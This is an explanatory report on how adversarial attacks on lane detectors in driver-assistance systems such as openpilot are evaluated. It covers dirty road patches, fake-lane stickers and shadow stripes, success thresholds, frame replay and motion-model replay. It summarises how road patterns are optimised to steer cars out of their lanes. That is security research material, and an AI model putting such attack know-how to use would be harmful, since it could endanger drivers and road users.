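# How attacks on lane detection, and defenses against them, are tested in simulation and on real roads

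## What is tested when a lane detector is attacked?

Automated lane centering (ALC) is a driver-assistance function that continuously steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane while the driver supervises. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) assessed the safety of a generic ALC system in 2018. Tesla, Cadillac, Honda, Toyota, Volvo and others sell cars with ALC. ALC depends on a lane detector, a model that finds lane lines in images from a forward-facing camera. Security researchers have shown that patterns on the road can make a lane detector detect lines in the wrong place.

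In 2019, researchers at Tencent reported that Tesla Autopilot followed fake-lane stickers, white stickers on a stretch of road without lane lines. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, introduced the dirty road patch (DRP), a printed patch that bends the detected lane and is made to look like a stained road repair. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026) deals with the negative shadow, a bright stripe of sunlight inside a shadow that a lane detector takes for a lane line.

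A successful attack can mean only that the detector erred, or it can mean that the car left its lane before an attentive driver could have stopped it. Whether an error moves the car out of its lane also depends on the steering controller, the limit on how fast the steering may turn, the car's momentum, and the driver, who should be watching. In the shadow study's simulator runs, for instance, the detector reported a single stripe as a lane line, but this was not enough to take the car off course.

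Researchers usually test openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software, which runs on a windshield-mounted device. Sato and colleagues chose it partly because it was the only production automated lane-centering system whose code they could inspect. They acknowledge that their results don't establish whether the systems in Teslas or Cadillacs have the same weakness.

### From camera image to steering wheel

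An ALC system works in three steps. The figures below come from Sato and colleagues' description of openpilot around version 0.7.0, which comma.ai released in December 2019, and may not hold for later releases.

In the first step, lane detection, the software crops the camera image to the stretch of road ahead and passes it to the lane detector 20 times a second, as a picture 512 pixels wide and 256 high. The detector outputs the left line, the right line and a predicted driving path, each as 192 points one meter apart, with an uncertainty for every point and a confidence for every line. Because lane lines rarely change much in a twentieth of a second, the detector also receives 512 numbers that it computed from the previous image, which make its output steadier. The result for one image therefore depends on the images before it, so a test on isolated photographs does not exercise the detector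 as it runs in a car.

The software then fits a smooth curve to each set of points and averages the curves, weighted by confidence, into a desired driving path. It uses model predictive control to calculate the steering angle that would keep the car closest to that path, given the car's speed, current steering angle and physical limits. It repeats these steps for each image, every 50 milliseconds.

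In the last step, actuation, the software turns the chosen steering angle into commands to the car. It sends 100 commands a second, and each can change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees. It sends five commands per image, so the steering can change by at most 1.25 degrees per image, even if a badly misread image leads the controller to request 90 degrees. An attack therefore has to mislead the detector over many images in a row to move the car far off course.

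All of these attacks target the lane detection step. The controller and the actuators work correctly throughout, but they follow an incorrect path.

### The driver and the clock

Cars usually pair ALC with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Together they make a Level 2 system, or "Partial Driving Automation", on the 0-to-5 scale in SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Most of the industry uses this engineering standard. According to NHTSA's chart of the levels, a Level 2 system helps continuously with both steering and speed, and the driver remains fully responsible for driving.

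SAE defines the levels by the role each party should play, regardless of what it does in practice, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is outside the scale because it intervenes only for a moment, though a Level 2 car may well have it too.

The criterion should include time because a driver is supervising the car. If a pattern takes ten seconds to draw a car over the line, an attentive driver has time to take the wheel, and the attack is more a nuisance than a danger. Sato and colleagues therefore defined success as making the car leave its lane faster than an average driver can react. For defense, comma.ai's documentation page *Safety* lists two requirements based on the same idea. The driver must be able to retake control at once by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its trajectory too quickly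 for the driver to react safely.

### The usual thresholds

Sato and colleagues derive the distance from the widths of the lane and the car. A car in the exact middle of its lane has half the spare width on either side, so it touches a lane line after moving sideways by

$$d = \frac{L - C}{2}$$

where *L* is the lane width and *C* the car width. Their car is a Toyota RAV4, measured with its mirrors, and their figures imply a width of 2.13 m. With a highway lane of 3.6 m the formula gives 0.735 m. With a local-road lane of 2.7 m it gives 0.285 m. Because *C* includes the mirrors, the car "leaves its lane" under this definition while its tires are still inside the line.

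The time limit is 2.5 seconds, based on a California handbook for commercial drivers that allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and another 0.75 to 1 second to act. British guidance and the US National Safety Council both use 3 seconds. Sato and colleagues chose the shortest figure to avoid overstating their attack's success.

To score a run, testers compare the vehicle's path under attack with its path in a benign run, which is the same test without the attack. The lateral deviation is the sideways distance between the two paths at each moment. The success time is the time from when the attack starts to take effect until the deviation first reaches the threshold. The attack succeeds if the success time is less than 2.5 seconds.

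A car can obey its actuation limits and still cross the lane line before the average driver in the California handbook has touched the controls. According to *Safety*, the limits that openpilot now observes allow a car to move 1 m sideways after 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation. These limits follow ISO 11270, the international standard for lane-keeping systems. iTeh Standards' *Intelligent transport systems* gives 3 m/s² as an example limit on sideways acceleration under that standard. A car that held that acceleration from the start would cover 0.735 m in about 0.7 seconds and 0.285 m in about 0.44. Real steering takes a moment to build up, so these times are too short, but they are far below the driver's 2.5 seconds.

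### What the thresholds leave out

Timing starts when the attack takes effect, but a pattern on the road is often visible earlier, and a driver who is wary of it may take over before then. Sato and colleagues tried to account for this with a survey in which they showed 100 people still images of the approach to a patch. Fewer than a quarter said they would take over before the attack took effect. This is some evidence that most drivers would not take over early, but people may respond differently in a moving car than they do to still images.

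The limit may also be too strict on the attack. The 2.5 seconds is how long a person takes to brake in ordinary driving. Sato and colleagues apply it to steering by analogy, reasoning that a driver whose car steers itself is as passive about the wheel as an ordinary driver is about the brake. The analogy is reasonable, but nobody measured the 2.5 seconds on drivers using ALC, and the true figure is probably longer. In a simulator study that they cite, 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Autopilot had stopped working. The essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* says more generally that a supervisor whose attention has drifted can need tens of seconds to understand the situation again. Even a driver who begins to act at 2.5 seconds needs more time to bring the car back.

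Timing stops when the car's deviation first reaches the threshold, so a car that touches the lane line and returns to its lane scores the same as one that continues into oncoming traffic. How much harm follows depends on what is beyond the line, which the threshold does not account for. To measure harm, researchers need a test that continues after the car crosses the line and includes something the car could hit.

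Lateral deviation is measured from the car's path in the benign run, so it matches the distance to the lane line only if that path keeps to the middle of the lane. If the benign path lies 0.2 m left of center, a deviation of 0.735 m to the right leaves the car 0.2 m short of the line, but the attack still counts as a success. The local-road threshold also depends heavily on the assumed lane width. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* gives 3.6 m as the typical width of a US street. On a lane that wide, the RAV4 would have to move 0.735 m to reach the line, more than two and a half times the usual local-road threshold.

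That study adopts the 2.5 seconds but not the distances. It measures the time until each scenario's outcome, such as a collision with an oncoming vehicle, so its success rates count a different event from those of Sato and colleagues.

### Open and closed loops

In a closed-loop test, the software's steering output moves the real or simulated car, which changes the images the software receives next. In an open-loop test, the steering output has no effect on those images.

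The difference matters because steering changes what the camera sees next. Suppose a pattern shifts the detected lane to the right. The software steers right, and the next images show more of the road's right side, with the pattern at a new angle. The detector may then find the true lines again and the software may steer back, or the new view may make the error worse. An open-loop test cannot distinguish these cases because its images come from a path that does not respond to the steering, so it can overstate or understate the attack's effect.

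*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) compares the two approaches by evaluating four major types of lane detector against three types of physical attack, once by conventional accuracy (how well the reported lines match the true ones) and once end to end. For the end-to-end evaluation, the researchers wrote code to connect the lane detectors to openpilot's steering control. They warn that the gap between accuracy scores and practical driving may prevent sound improvement of lane detectors.

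A closed-loop test can still leave many conditions fixed. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) first used recorded highway images and a simple mathematical model of the car's motion at 20 m/s. The researchers said they then moved to the LGSVL driving simulator because the recording fixed the car's speed and the frame rate, making both hard to vary.

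### Five settings for a test

Frame replay feeds the detector recorded images with the attack pattern drawn in. Motion-model replay warps each frame of the recorded video to show what the camera would see if the car followed the computed steering. In software-in-the-loop simulation, real driving software controls a simulated car using simulated camera images. A bridge sends the images to the software and the steering commands back to the simulator. A scaled road testbed is a model road built to a fixed scale, with either a real camera device viewing it or a small vehicle driving on it.

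To test an attack in a real car, researchers either put the pattern on the ground and drive toward it, or use trace injection. In trace injection, they replace the lane detector's live output with output recorded under attack elsewhere, so the car responds to a pattern that isn't there.

| Setting | Is the pattern real? | Is the camera image real? | Is the car's motion real? | Are other safety features real? | Loop |
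|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame replay | No, drawn into the images | Recorded, then edited | Recorded; does not respond to steering | No | Open |
| Motion-model replay | No, drawn into the images | Recorded, then edited and warped | No, computed from a simple motion model | No | Closed |
| Simulator | No, part of a virtual scene | No, rendered | No, computed by a physics engine | Usually absent | Closed |
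| Scaled road | Yes, at small scale | Yes | No; the camera stands still, moves by hand or rides on a small vehicle | No | Open, unless the software steers the vehicle |
| Real car, pattern on the ground | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the car has them switched on | Closed |
| Real car, trace injection | No | Yes, but it no longer affects the steering | Yes | Yes, if the car has them switched on | Broken at the lane detector |

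A test lower in the table can be less realistic in some respects than one above it. A printed patch on a scaled road is a real object under real light, which no simulator can provide, but Sato and colleagues viewed theirs with a camera on a tripod and could measure only the steering angle that openpilot requested. Their simulator covered a complete drive ending in a collision, but did not include emergency braking. Their trace injection test on a 2019 Toyota Camry included emergency braking, but not the physical patch.

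Only a test in which a real car drives at a real pattern includes every part of the attack at once. Sato and colleagues did not run that test because their Camry would not engage openpilot below 28 mph, which made the experiment dangerous, and they had no private track on which to lay a patch. They tested the parts separately instead. This was sensible, but none of the separate tests can check the underlying assumption that a lane detector in a moving car, given camera images of a printed patch on asphalt, would produce much the same output as they recorded in the simulator and injected into the Camry.

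## What can replaying recorded frames show?

Frame replay is the simplest test of an attack on a lane detector. Testers run the detector on recorded images with the attack pattern drawn in, and compare the detected lines with the true ones. A flat pattern changes shape on camera as the car approaches, so testers usually convert the image to a bird's-eye view, where a meter of road always covers the same number of pixels. They draw the pattern there and convert the image back to the driver's view.

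Frame replay is open-loop, so it can show whether and how often a pattern misleads a detector, but not whether the car would leave its lane.

### Many patterns on many detectors

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* began with a frame-level stage. The researchers brightened a stripe of road in an image and ran three published detectors on the result: CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet. They chose these for their high reported accuracy and their different designs. They scored each image by the overlap

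$$\gamma = \frac{|P \cap M|}{|P|}$$

where *P* is the set of pixels in the stripe and *M* the set of pixels that the detector labeled as lane line. A score of 1 means that the detector took the whole stripe for a line. They also recorded a yes-or-no result for each detector.

In one experiment, the researchers tried 2,000 stripes of different shapes and positions, all at the brightest of six settings. TwinLiteNet misidentified 403 of them as lane lines (20%), CLRerNet 263 (13%) and HybridNets 211 (11%). These rates depend on which stripes were chosen, so they are more useful for comparing the detectors than for predicting how often a real stripe would be misidentified.

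The researchers then took every stripe that had worked and reduced its contrast with the surrounding road, without changing its shape, its position or the rest of the image. The false line disappeared in 99.3% of cases for TwinLiteNet, 99.1% for HybridNets and 84.4% for CLRerNet. As a control, they made the same adjustment to a similar-sized area of road elsewhere in the image, which removed the false line in only 18.1%, 4.3% and 1.5% of cases respectively. This is good evidence that the stripe's brightness causes the error, but weaker evidence for the study's wider explanation that detectors are vulnerable because of how they remove shadows from images. The researchers say they did not isolate any particular shadow-removal step.

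This experiment would be very hard to run on a road, where the sun moves and no two approaches are identical. With recorded images, testers can change one property while holding everything else fixed, and do so thousands of times. In another part of the study, the researchers varied four properties of the stripe over four levels each, at six brightness settings, with about 100 stripes per combination, for a total of roughly 9,600 edited images and 28,800 detector runs. At 75 images a second, a speed that *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* quotes for one detector, those runs would take under seven minutes, not counting the editing. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, needed up to 20 to 30 minutes to simulate a single driving scenario on a desktop computer.

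Researchers also often score defenses on recorded frames because doing so takes few resources. But an edited image leaves out some of the physics of a real scene. The shadow study matched its brightness settings to daytime scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, rather than to measurements of sunlight on asphalt. Researchers also edit frames after the camera has set its exposure, whereas a real bright stripe could change the exposure of the whole image.

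### What one fooled frame does to a car

Openpilot 0.7.0 limits how far the steering can turn between images, so a detector error in a single image barely moves the car. Sato and colleagues calculate that such an error moves a car traveling at 45 mph sideways by at most 0.3 mm.

The car keeps a slight change of heading after the steering returns to center. If the wheel turns the permitted 1.25 degrees during one image and turns back during the next, the car assumed below points about 0.03 degrees off its original heading. At 20 m/s, it would take about 26 seconds to drift 0.285 m, the local-road threshold. In that time the software receives more than 500 new images, any of which can prompt a correction.

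The result is very different if the error persists. The following rough estimate, which does not come from any of the studies, assumes that the car holds a constant speed *v*, the steering turns in one direction at the full permitted rate, the steering wheel turns 15 degrees for every degree at the front wheels, and the wheelbase (the distance between the axles) is 2.66 m.

The permitted rate is 25 degrees a second at the steering wheel, or about 0.029 radians a second at the front wheels. At small angles, the curvature of the car's path is the front-wheel angle divided by the wheelbase. Curvature therefore grows at a steady rate *k* of about 0.011 per meter per second. The heading changes in proportion to the accumulated curvature, and the sideways drift *y* in proportion to the accumulated heading, which gives

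$$\theta(t) = \frac{v k t^2}{2}, \qquad y(t) = \frac{v^2 k t^3}{6}$$

Drift grows with the cube of time, so doubling the duration of the error multiplies the drift by eight. At 20 m/s the car drifts about 1 cm in a quarter of a second, 9 cm in half a second and 0.285 m in about 0.73 seconds. At 29 m/s it reaches the highway threshold of 0.735 m in about 0.78 seconds. To cause either of the last two drifts, the detector has to be wrong for about 15 or 16 images in a row.

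The highway figure underestimates how long the attack takes. By 0.78 seconds, the formula gives the car a sideways acceleration of about 7 m/s², more than twice the 3 m/s² given as an example limit under ISO 11270. With sideways acceleration capped at 3 m/s², the car takes about 0.86 seconds to reach the threshold on the highway, and the local-road figure barely changes.

Sato and colleagues measured average success times of 0.886 to 0.903 seconds across 80 highway and local-road scenarios with openpilot 0.7.0. These are only slightly longer than the estimate, which suggests that their patches kept the steering close to its limit for most of the run. But they computed the car's path with the same simple kind of motion model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

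The arithmetic also shows why a success rate over separate images is a poor predictor of whether a car will leave its lane. Suppose a pattern fools a detector in 20 of 40 images, a success rate of 50%. The car leaves its lane if those 20 images are consecutive, but hardly moves sideways if they alternate with the others, because the steering keeps returning toward center. Treating images separately is also a problem when designing attacks, since patches that Sato and colleagues optimized on a single frame worked far less often than patches optimized over a sequence.

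### When a better score means a worse drive

*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* directly tested whether scores on individual frames predict how a car drives. It used four detectors that find lane lines in different ways. SCNN classifies every pixel as line or background. UltraFast picks one position for each line in each row of the image. PolyLaneNet fits a curve, and LaneATT starts from straight candidate lines and shifts them sideways.

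The researchers attacked each detector with a dirty road patch designed with full access to the model, a dirty road patch designed only by querying the model, and a drawn lane line, also designed by querying. They first measured the detectors' conventional scores, accuracy and F1, on 30 clips from TuSimple, a standard benchmark dataset for lane detection. One attack to the left and one to the right per clip gave 60 scenarios. Accuracy is the share of sampled image rows in which the detected line lies within 20 pixels of the true one. F1 counts a line as found if its accuracy is at least 0.85, and combines the share of detected lines that are correct with the share of true lines that the detector found.

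For the driving part, they used motion-model replay with openpilot 0.7.0's steering control on 20 highway recordings from comma.ai's comma2k19 dataset. They again attacked in both directions and applied the usual highway threshold and time limit. The table gives the results for the drawn line, counting only deviations in the intended direction as successes. As a control, the last column gives how often the car strayed more than 0.735 m from the human driver's recorded path without an attack.

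| Detector | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with drawn line | Attack success in driving test | Strayed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 78% | 90% | 20% |
| SCNN | 89% | 72% | 58% | 30% |
| UltraFast | 87% | 58% | 83% | 25% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 68% | 30% | 5% |

LaneATT had the highest accuracy under this attack, yet a car using it was the easiest to steer out of its lane. PolyLaneNet had the lowest accuracy without an attack, but a car using it was the hardest to steer out of its lane. The study calls the accuracy and steering results completely opposite, which is a little too strong because UltraFast did badly on both.

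Part of the conflict arises because the researchers ranked detectors by their accuracy under attack, which favors detectors that were more accurate to begin with. Ranking them by how much accuracy they lost gives a different order. The drawn line lowered PolyLaneNet's accuracy by 4 percentage points, LaneATT's by 16, SCNN's by 17 and UltraFast's by 29. PolyLaneNet also lost the least accuracy to the patch designed with full access. If the researchers had scored this loss, they could have used frame replay to identify the detector that drove best under these two attacks, though not to see how badly LaneATT drove.

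The study offers several reasons for the mismatch. The 20-pixel limit has no basis in driving. The researchers argue that a car can stay in its lane even when the detected lines are more than 20 pixels off, provided they run parallel to the real ones. (The errors on the two sides must also roughly cancel, or the detected center of the lane shifts.) Under one set of attacks to the left, SCNN's lines bent sharply but scored 79%, higher than the 76% for PolyLaneNet's lines, which stayed roughly parallel. The score also gives distant points the same weight as near ones, which matter more for steering. Finally, the usual benchmark doesn't distinguish the lines of the car's own lane from those of neighboring lanes, so the researchers scored only the car's own lane.

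The comparison is imperfect because the two parts used different recordings and the driving part used wider patches. The TuSimple images are brighter and have more contrast, and all four detectors had been trained on TuSimple, so LaneATT may have done badly in the driving part because the images were unfamiliar. PolyLaneNet tends to report straight lines, which helps on highways that are mostly straight. A detector that strays in 20% or 30% of drives without any attack also gives less reliable driving results, although measuring deviation from the benign run removes some of that error. The results support the conclusion that a higher accuracy score does not guarantee better driving under attack, but they do not establish which of the four designs is safest.

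### Errors that accumulate

Researchers who test driving networks without attacks have found a similar gap. They call a test offline if it uses recorded or pre-generated images, and online if the network drives. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction error can differ greatly in how well they drive.

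This can happen, for example, because an average of absolute errors ignores their direction. Two networks whose steering is always wrong by 1 degree at the steering wheel have the same average error, 1 degree. If one network's errors alternate between left and right, the car stays close to its path, but if the other's are always to the left, a car at 20 m/s drifts about 0.35 m in two seconds, on the assumptions used above, unless something corrects it. An attack on a lane detector is designed to produce errors that stay in one direction.

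*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) was presented as the first empirical comparison of the two kinds of test. Ul Haq and colleagues extended this comparison to three networks that compute steering angles directly from camera images: Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda. They ran 90 scenarios in the PreScan simulator. A network passed the offline test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and the online test if the car stayed within about 1 m of the lane center. The offline images came from the same simulator, so differences between real and rendered images cannot explain the results.

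The offline and online tests disagreed in 45.5% of scenarios for Autumn, 63.3% for Chauffeur and 60.0% for Komanda. In all but two of the 152 disagreements, the network passed offline and failed online. In one example, the error was below 1 degree in every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the center of the lane. The researchers attribute this to small errors accumulating as the car moves, which an offline test cannot reproduce. They also looked for road and weather conditions under which an offline test would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule predicted agreement only 71% of the time.

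The size of the disagreement depends partly on the limits used to decide whether a test is passed. Ul Haq and colleagues derived the 2.5-degree limit by assuming a speed of 30 km/h, the slowest on their normal roads. At twice that speed, the same steering error produces about four times the drift in the same time, so the offline test was lenient for faster cars. They report that halving the limit changes the counts but leaves many disagreements.

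Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) made a more serious objection in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*. The original comparison averaged the error over a whole scenario, so a long stretch of good driving could hide a few bad seconds. It also took the correct steering angles from an autopilot that followed a different path and therefore saw different images. Stocco and colleagues looked only at the images just before a failure and took the correct angles from the most similar labeled images they could find. The offline and online results then mostly agreed, both in a simulator and on a small radio-controlled car.

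Their result shows that the errors behind a failure are visible in individual frames, if the tester has the right frames. But they obtained those frames by letting the network drive until it failed. A recording of a human driver keeping to the lane contains no images from a car that is half a meter off course and pointing at the next lane. Better offline measures may predict driving more accurately. Codevilla and colleagues improved the correlation between offline results and driving quality by choosing their test data and metrics more carefully. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes another measure, but still describes it as unclear whether current offline practice reflects performance on the road.

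These studies concern ordinary errors in networks that steer directly, so their percentages do not apply to attacks on lane detectors. The kind of mistake may differ too. When offline tests were wrong in the study by Ul Haq and colleagues, they had almost always missed a failure, but a frame test of an attack can also overstate the attack's effect. For example, the single bright stripe in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* would count as a success in a frame test, but in the simulator the software fell back on the curb or the original lane line as the car moved forward.

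## How can recorded video be made to respond to steering?

Motion-model replay makes recorded video respond to steering without a real car or a simulated world. After each steering command, the test program uses a motion model to compute where the car would be, then shifts and rotates the next recorded frame to show the road from that position.

Developers of self-driving networks used this technique before security researchers did. The simulator in NVIDIA's *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) warped recorded video to follow a network's steering, and returned the virtual car to the lane center whenever it strayed more than a meter. *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018) describes a simulator that runs two motion models in parallel, one with the human driver's steering and one with the network's, and transforms the images according to the difference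 between the two paths. Sato and colleagues apply the same idea to a road with a patch on it.

### One frame of the replay

Their program handles each frame in seven steps:

1. Project the recorded frame from the driver's view to a bird's-eye view.
2. Draw the patch into the bird's-eye view. The number of pixels per meter, calculated from the recorded drive, keeps the patch at the same spot on the road in every frame.
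3. Compute the car's new position and heading from its previous state and the last steering command, using a motion model.
4. Subtract the position and heading that the car had in the recording, and shift and rotate the bird's-eye view by the difference.
5. Project the result back to the driver's view.
6. Crop it to the stretch of road that openpilot passes to its lane detector.
7. Run openpilot on the cropped image and use its steering command in step 3 of the next frame.

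The motion model in step 3 is the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that each wheel rolls exactly where it points, without slipping sideways. In its simplest form, the equations are

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v}{L}\tan\varphi$$

where *x* and *y* give the position of the middle of the rear axle, *θ* is the car's heading, *v* its speed, *L* the wheelbase and *φ* the angle of the front wheels. Here a dot means a rate of change, so the program multiplies each rate by a short time step and adds the result to the previous value. To get *φ*, it divides the steering-wheel angle by the car's steering ratio.

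Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, give the wheelbase of a 2017 Toyota RAV4 as 2.65 m. If that car travels at 20 m/s with its front wheels turned 1 degree, its heading changes by about 7.5 degrees a second. The same equations lead to the earlier estimate that drift grows with the cube of time, provided the angles are small and the steering angle changes at a steady rate.

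### Patches on 80 recorded drives

Sato and colleagues took 40 10-second clips from comma2k19, a dataset of more than 33 hours of driving between San Jose and San Francisco in a 2017 RAV4. Half the clips show highways and half show local roads, all with clear road ahead. The researchers attacked each clip once to the left and once to the right, which gave 80 scenarios, and scored openpilot 0.7.0 against the usual thresholds.

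Patches at three levels of visibility were tested in 80 scenarios. The faintest succeeded in 78 of them (97.5%), with a mean success time of 0.903 seconds. The other two succeeded in all 80, with means of 0.887 and 0.886 seconds. These means cover only the successful runs.

The researchers designed a separate patch for each scenario and tested it with the same clip, motion model and software they had used to design it. The results therefore show the attack's best case, in which the attacker can predict the car's path and camera images almost perfectly. The 80 scenarios also come from only 40 clips, one car model and one part of California. Even if they were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate of about 96%.

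Each run also started with the car only a few meters from the patch. On a road, the detector would pick up the patch from much farther away, and the software might start steering earlier, in either direction.

The researchers repeated the test on two older openpilot versions whose detectors have different network designs, with new patches for each. The patches succeeded in 90% of scenarios on version 0.6.6 and 100% on version 0.5.9, with mean success times of 0.940 and 0.919 seconds. Patches designed for one version had an average success rate of 63% on the other two. That is a better estimate of how often an attack would succeed if the attacker had the wrong version of the software, although all three detectors came from the same company.

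They also compared the dirty road patch with two simpler attacks on the same area of road. One was a patch designed for randomly shifted and rotated views of a single frame. The other was a straight white line, for which they tried many positions and kept the best result.

| Length of the attacked area | Dirty road patch | Single-frame patch | Drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.25% | 0% | 2.5% |
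| 18 m | 82.5% | 8.75% | 13.75% |
| 24 m | 90.75% | 21.25% | 31.25% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 53.75% |

(The figure of 90.75% must contain a small error. With 80 scenarios, each success adds 1.25 percentage points, so the nearest possible rates are 90% and 91.25%.)

All three attacks worked better over a longer stretch of road, as expected if the detector has to be wrong for many images in a row. A car at 20 m/s crosses 12 m in 0.6 seconds and 36 m in 1.8 seconds. Even when steering at the permitted limit, it needs about 0.73 seconds to reach just the local-road threshold, so a short patch leaves little time to spare.

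The dirty road patch's advantage over the single-frame patch suggests that accounting for the car's changing view makes an attack much more effective. But the images used to design the dirty road patches came from the same replay used to test all three attacks, so some of the advantage may come from patches that suit the replay. How much of it would remain on a road depends on how closely the warped images match real ones.

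### Errors in the car's position

A real car won't follow the computed path exactly. To test whether their patches would still work, Sato and colleagues shifted the simulated car by a random amount, both lengthwise and sideways, at each of the 100 control steps per second. From published measurements of the bicycle model, they estimated its typical error at 8 mm per step. They tried four maximum shifts, from 12 to 96 mm. The patches succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios at each of the three smaller settings and in 95% at the largest, where the car was typically about 1 m from the path assumed in the design.

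This is less reassuring about the motion model than it seems, because random errors largely cancel. Errors of 8 mm per step typically add up to about 8 cm in one second if each is randomly left or right, but to 80 cm if they are all in the same direction. A model that ignores tire slip would tend to make errors in the same direction, since it would overestimate how much the car turns at every step of a hard turn.

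The random shifts may also have helped the attack. Mean success times were 0.795 to 0.869 seconds with the shifts and 0.887 seconds without them. At the largest setting, 0.8 seconds of random shifts would typically move the car about 0.5 m sideways, more than the local-road threshold, if the software did not correct for them. A control run with the same shifts and no patch would show how many successes were due to the patch.

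In another test, the researchers combined moderate random shifts with 27 starting positions, nine across the lane at each of three distances from the patch. The success rate was 98% to 100% from the middle of the lane, 93% to 94% from the far left and 88% to 89% from the far right. Distance made almost no difference, but the three distances spanned only 1 m, roughly how far the car travels between two images.

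### Replay with other detectors

Sato and Chen used motion-model replay to test the same four detectors as *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*. They used 100 one-second clips from comma2k19 and the steering control from openpilot 0.6.6, and measured the car's largest deviation from the lane center in each clip. The detectors had been trained on TuSimple images, and the researchers also retrained them on other comma2k19 clips and repeated the evaluation. The table gives the average deviation for each detector.

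| Detector | No attack | Attack | No attack, retrained | Attack, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.21 m | 0.48 m | 0.20 m | 0.52 m |
| UltraFast | 0.18 m | 0.58 m | 0.18 m | 0.62 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.20 m | 0.38 m | 0.13 m | 0.54 m |
| LaneATT | 0.21 m | 0.72 m | 0.14 m | 0.71 m |

The retraining hardly changed LaneATT's deviation under attack, so unfamiliar images were apparently not the only reason it did badly. PolyLaneNet did lose its clear lead. Sato and Chen still describe it as the most robust of the four after retraining, but SCNN's average deviation was slightly smaller.

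They also compared the deviation with the detector's accuracy, clip by clip. Without an attack, the correlation was between −0.57 and −0.65 for each detector, which indicates that the car tended to stay closer to the center on clips where the detector was more accurate. They instead take the negative correlation as a sign that more accurate detectors may drive worse, but a larger deviation means worse driving. Under attack, the correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.08, which supports the narrower conclusion that accuracy is a poor guide to how far an attacked car will stray.

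### How far to trust the warped images

The bird's-eye projection treats everything in the image as flat on the road. This works for lane lines and patches, but it distorts barriers, trees and other cars when the view shifts. The shift also leaves blank areas that the camera did not record. Sato and colleagues show a frame shifted by 1 m and rotated by 10 degrees. Its edges are distorted and partly missing, but the crop used by the lane detector is complete. By the earlier estimate, a car has moved 0.735 m and turned about 5.5 degrees when it reaches the highway threshold, so the part of the run that matters, up to that threshold, stays within the range of this example.

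Replay can test whether a car reaches the lane line, but it is poorly suited to testing whether the car then recovers or hits something. The simulator in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) returns the car to the center of the road when it strays too far from the recorded path, because the recording no longer shows enough of what the car's camera would see. This reset is acceptable when comparing versions of a driving network, but it would erase the result of an attack.

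A lane detector can still produce different output on a complete crop than on a real photograph. Sato and Chen call the distortion in their images "very slight", but this is a judgment about how the images look. A stronger check would be to drive a car at a measured distance from the lane center, photograph the road, and compare the detector's output on those photographs with its output on warped images of the same place.

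The simple treatment of the car's motion probably favors the attack. Sato and colleagues set the speed to the road's speed limit, whereas Sato and Chen used the recorded speeds. If the steering turns at a fixed rate, drift over a given time grows with the square of the speed, so a car going 10% below the limit drifts 19% less. Tire slip matters more at high speeds, where most cars turn less sharply than the bicycle model predicts. Sato and Chen acknowledge the model's errors and say that a more accurate model would need details such as the car's mass and tire stiffness.

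A success time of 0.9 seconds is well below the limit of 2.5 seconds, so a moderately slower response would not by itself save the driver. But the car might then pass the patch before it deviates far enough, since at 29 m/s it crosses a 36 m patch in about 1.2 seconds. The researchers' patches also worked in LGSVL, which provides a partial check because it models the contact between tires and road.

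Drawing the patch into the images digitally can make an attack seem stronger or weaker than it is. According to *ALLUDE* (2026), an error of a couple of pixels in positioning a patch can make it look very different from one frame to the next, which leads testers to overestimate attacks and underestimate defenses. A patch that doesn't match the scene's lighting can instead fail in a realistic simulation.

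*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) measured this kind of error on patches attached to signs and household objects. They photographed printed patches in seven scenes, measured how often the patches fooled an image classifier, and compared the results with two predictions for the same camera positions. For the first prediction, they transformed a flat image of the patch and pasted it into the view. For the second, they built the patch into a 3D reconstruction of the scene made by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many translucent blobs fitted to photographs.

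Across all views, the printed patches succeeded 45.3% of the time. The predicted rate was 51.7% with pasted patches and 46.0% with the 3D reconstruction. With pasted patches, the errors were much larger from some views, where the predicted rate was either too high or too low. At less than 1 m and an angle of 45 degrees or more, it was 59.85%, while the printed patches succeeded only 0.19% of the time. At the same distance but nearly head-on, it was 50.0%, while the actual rate was 62.6%.

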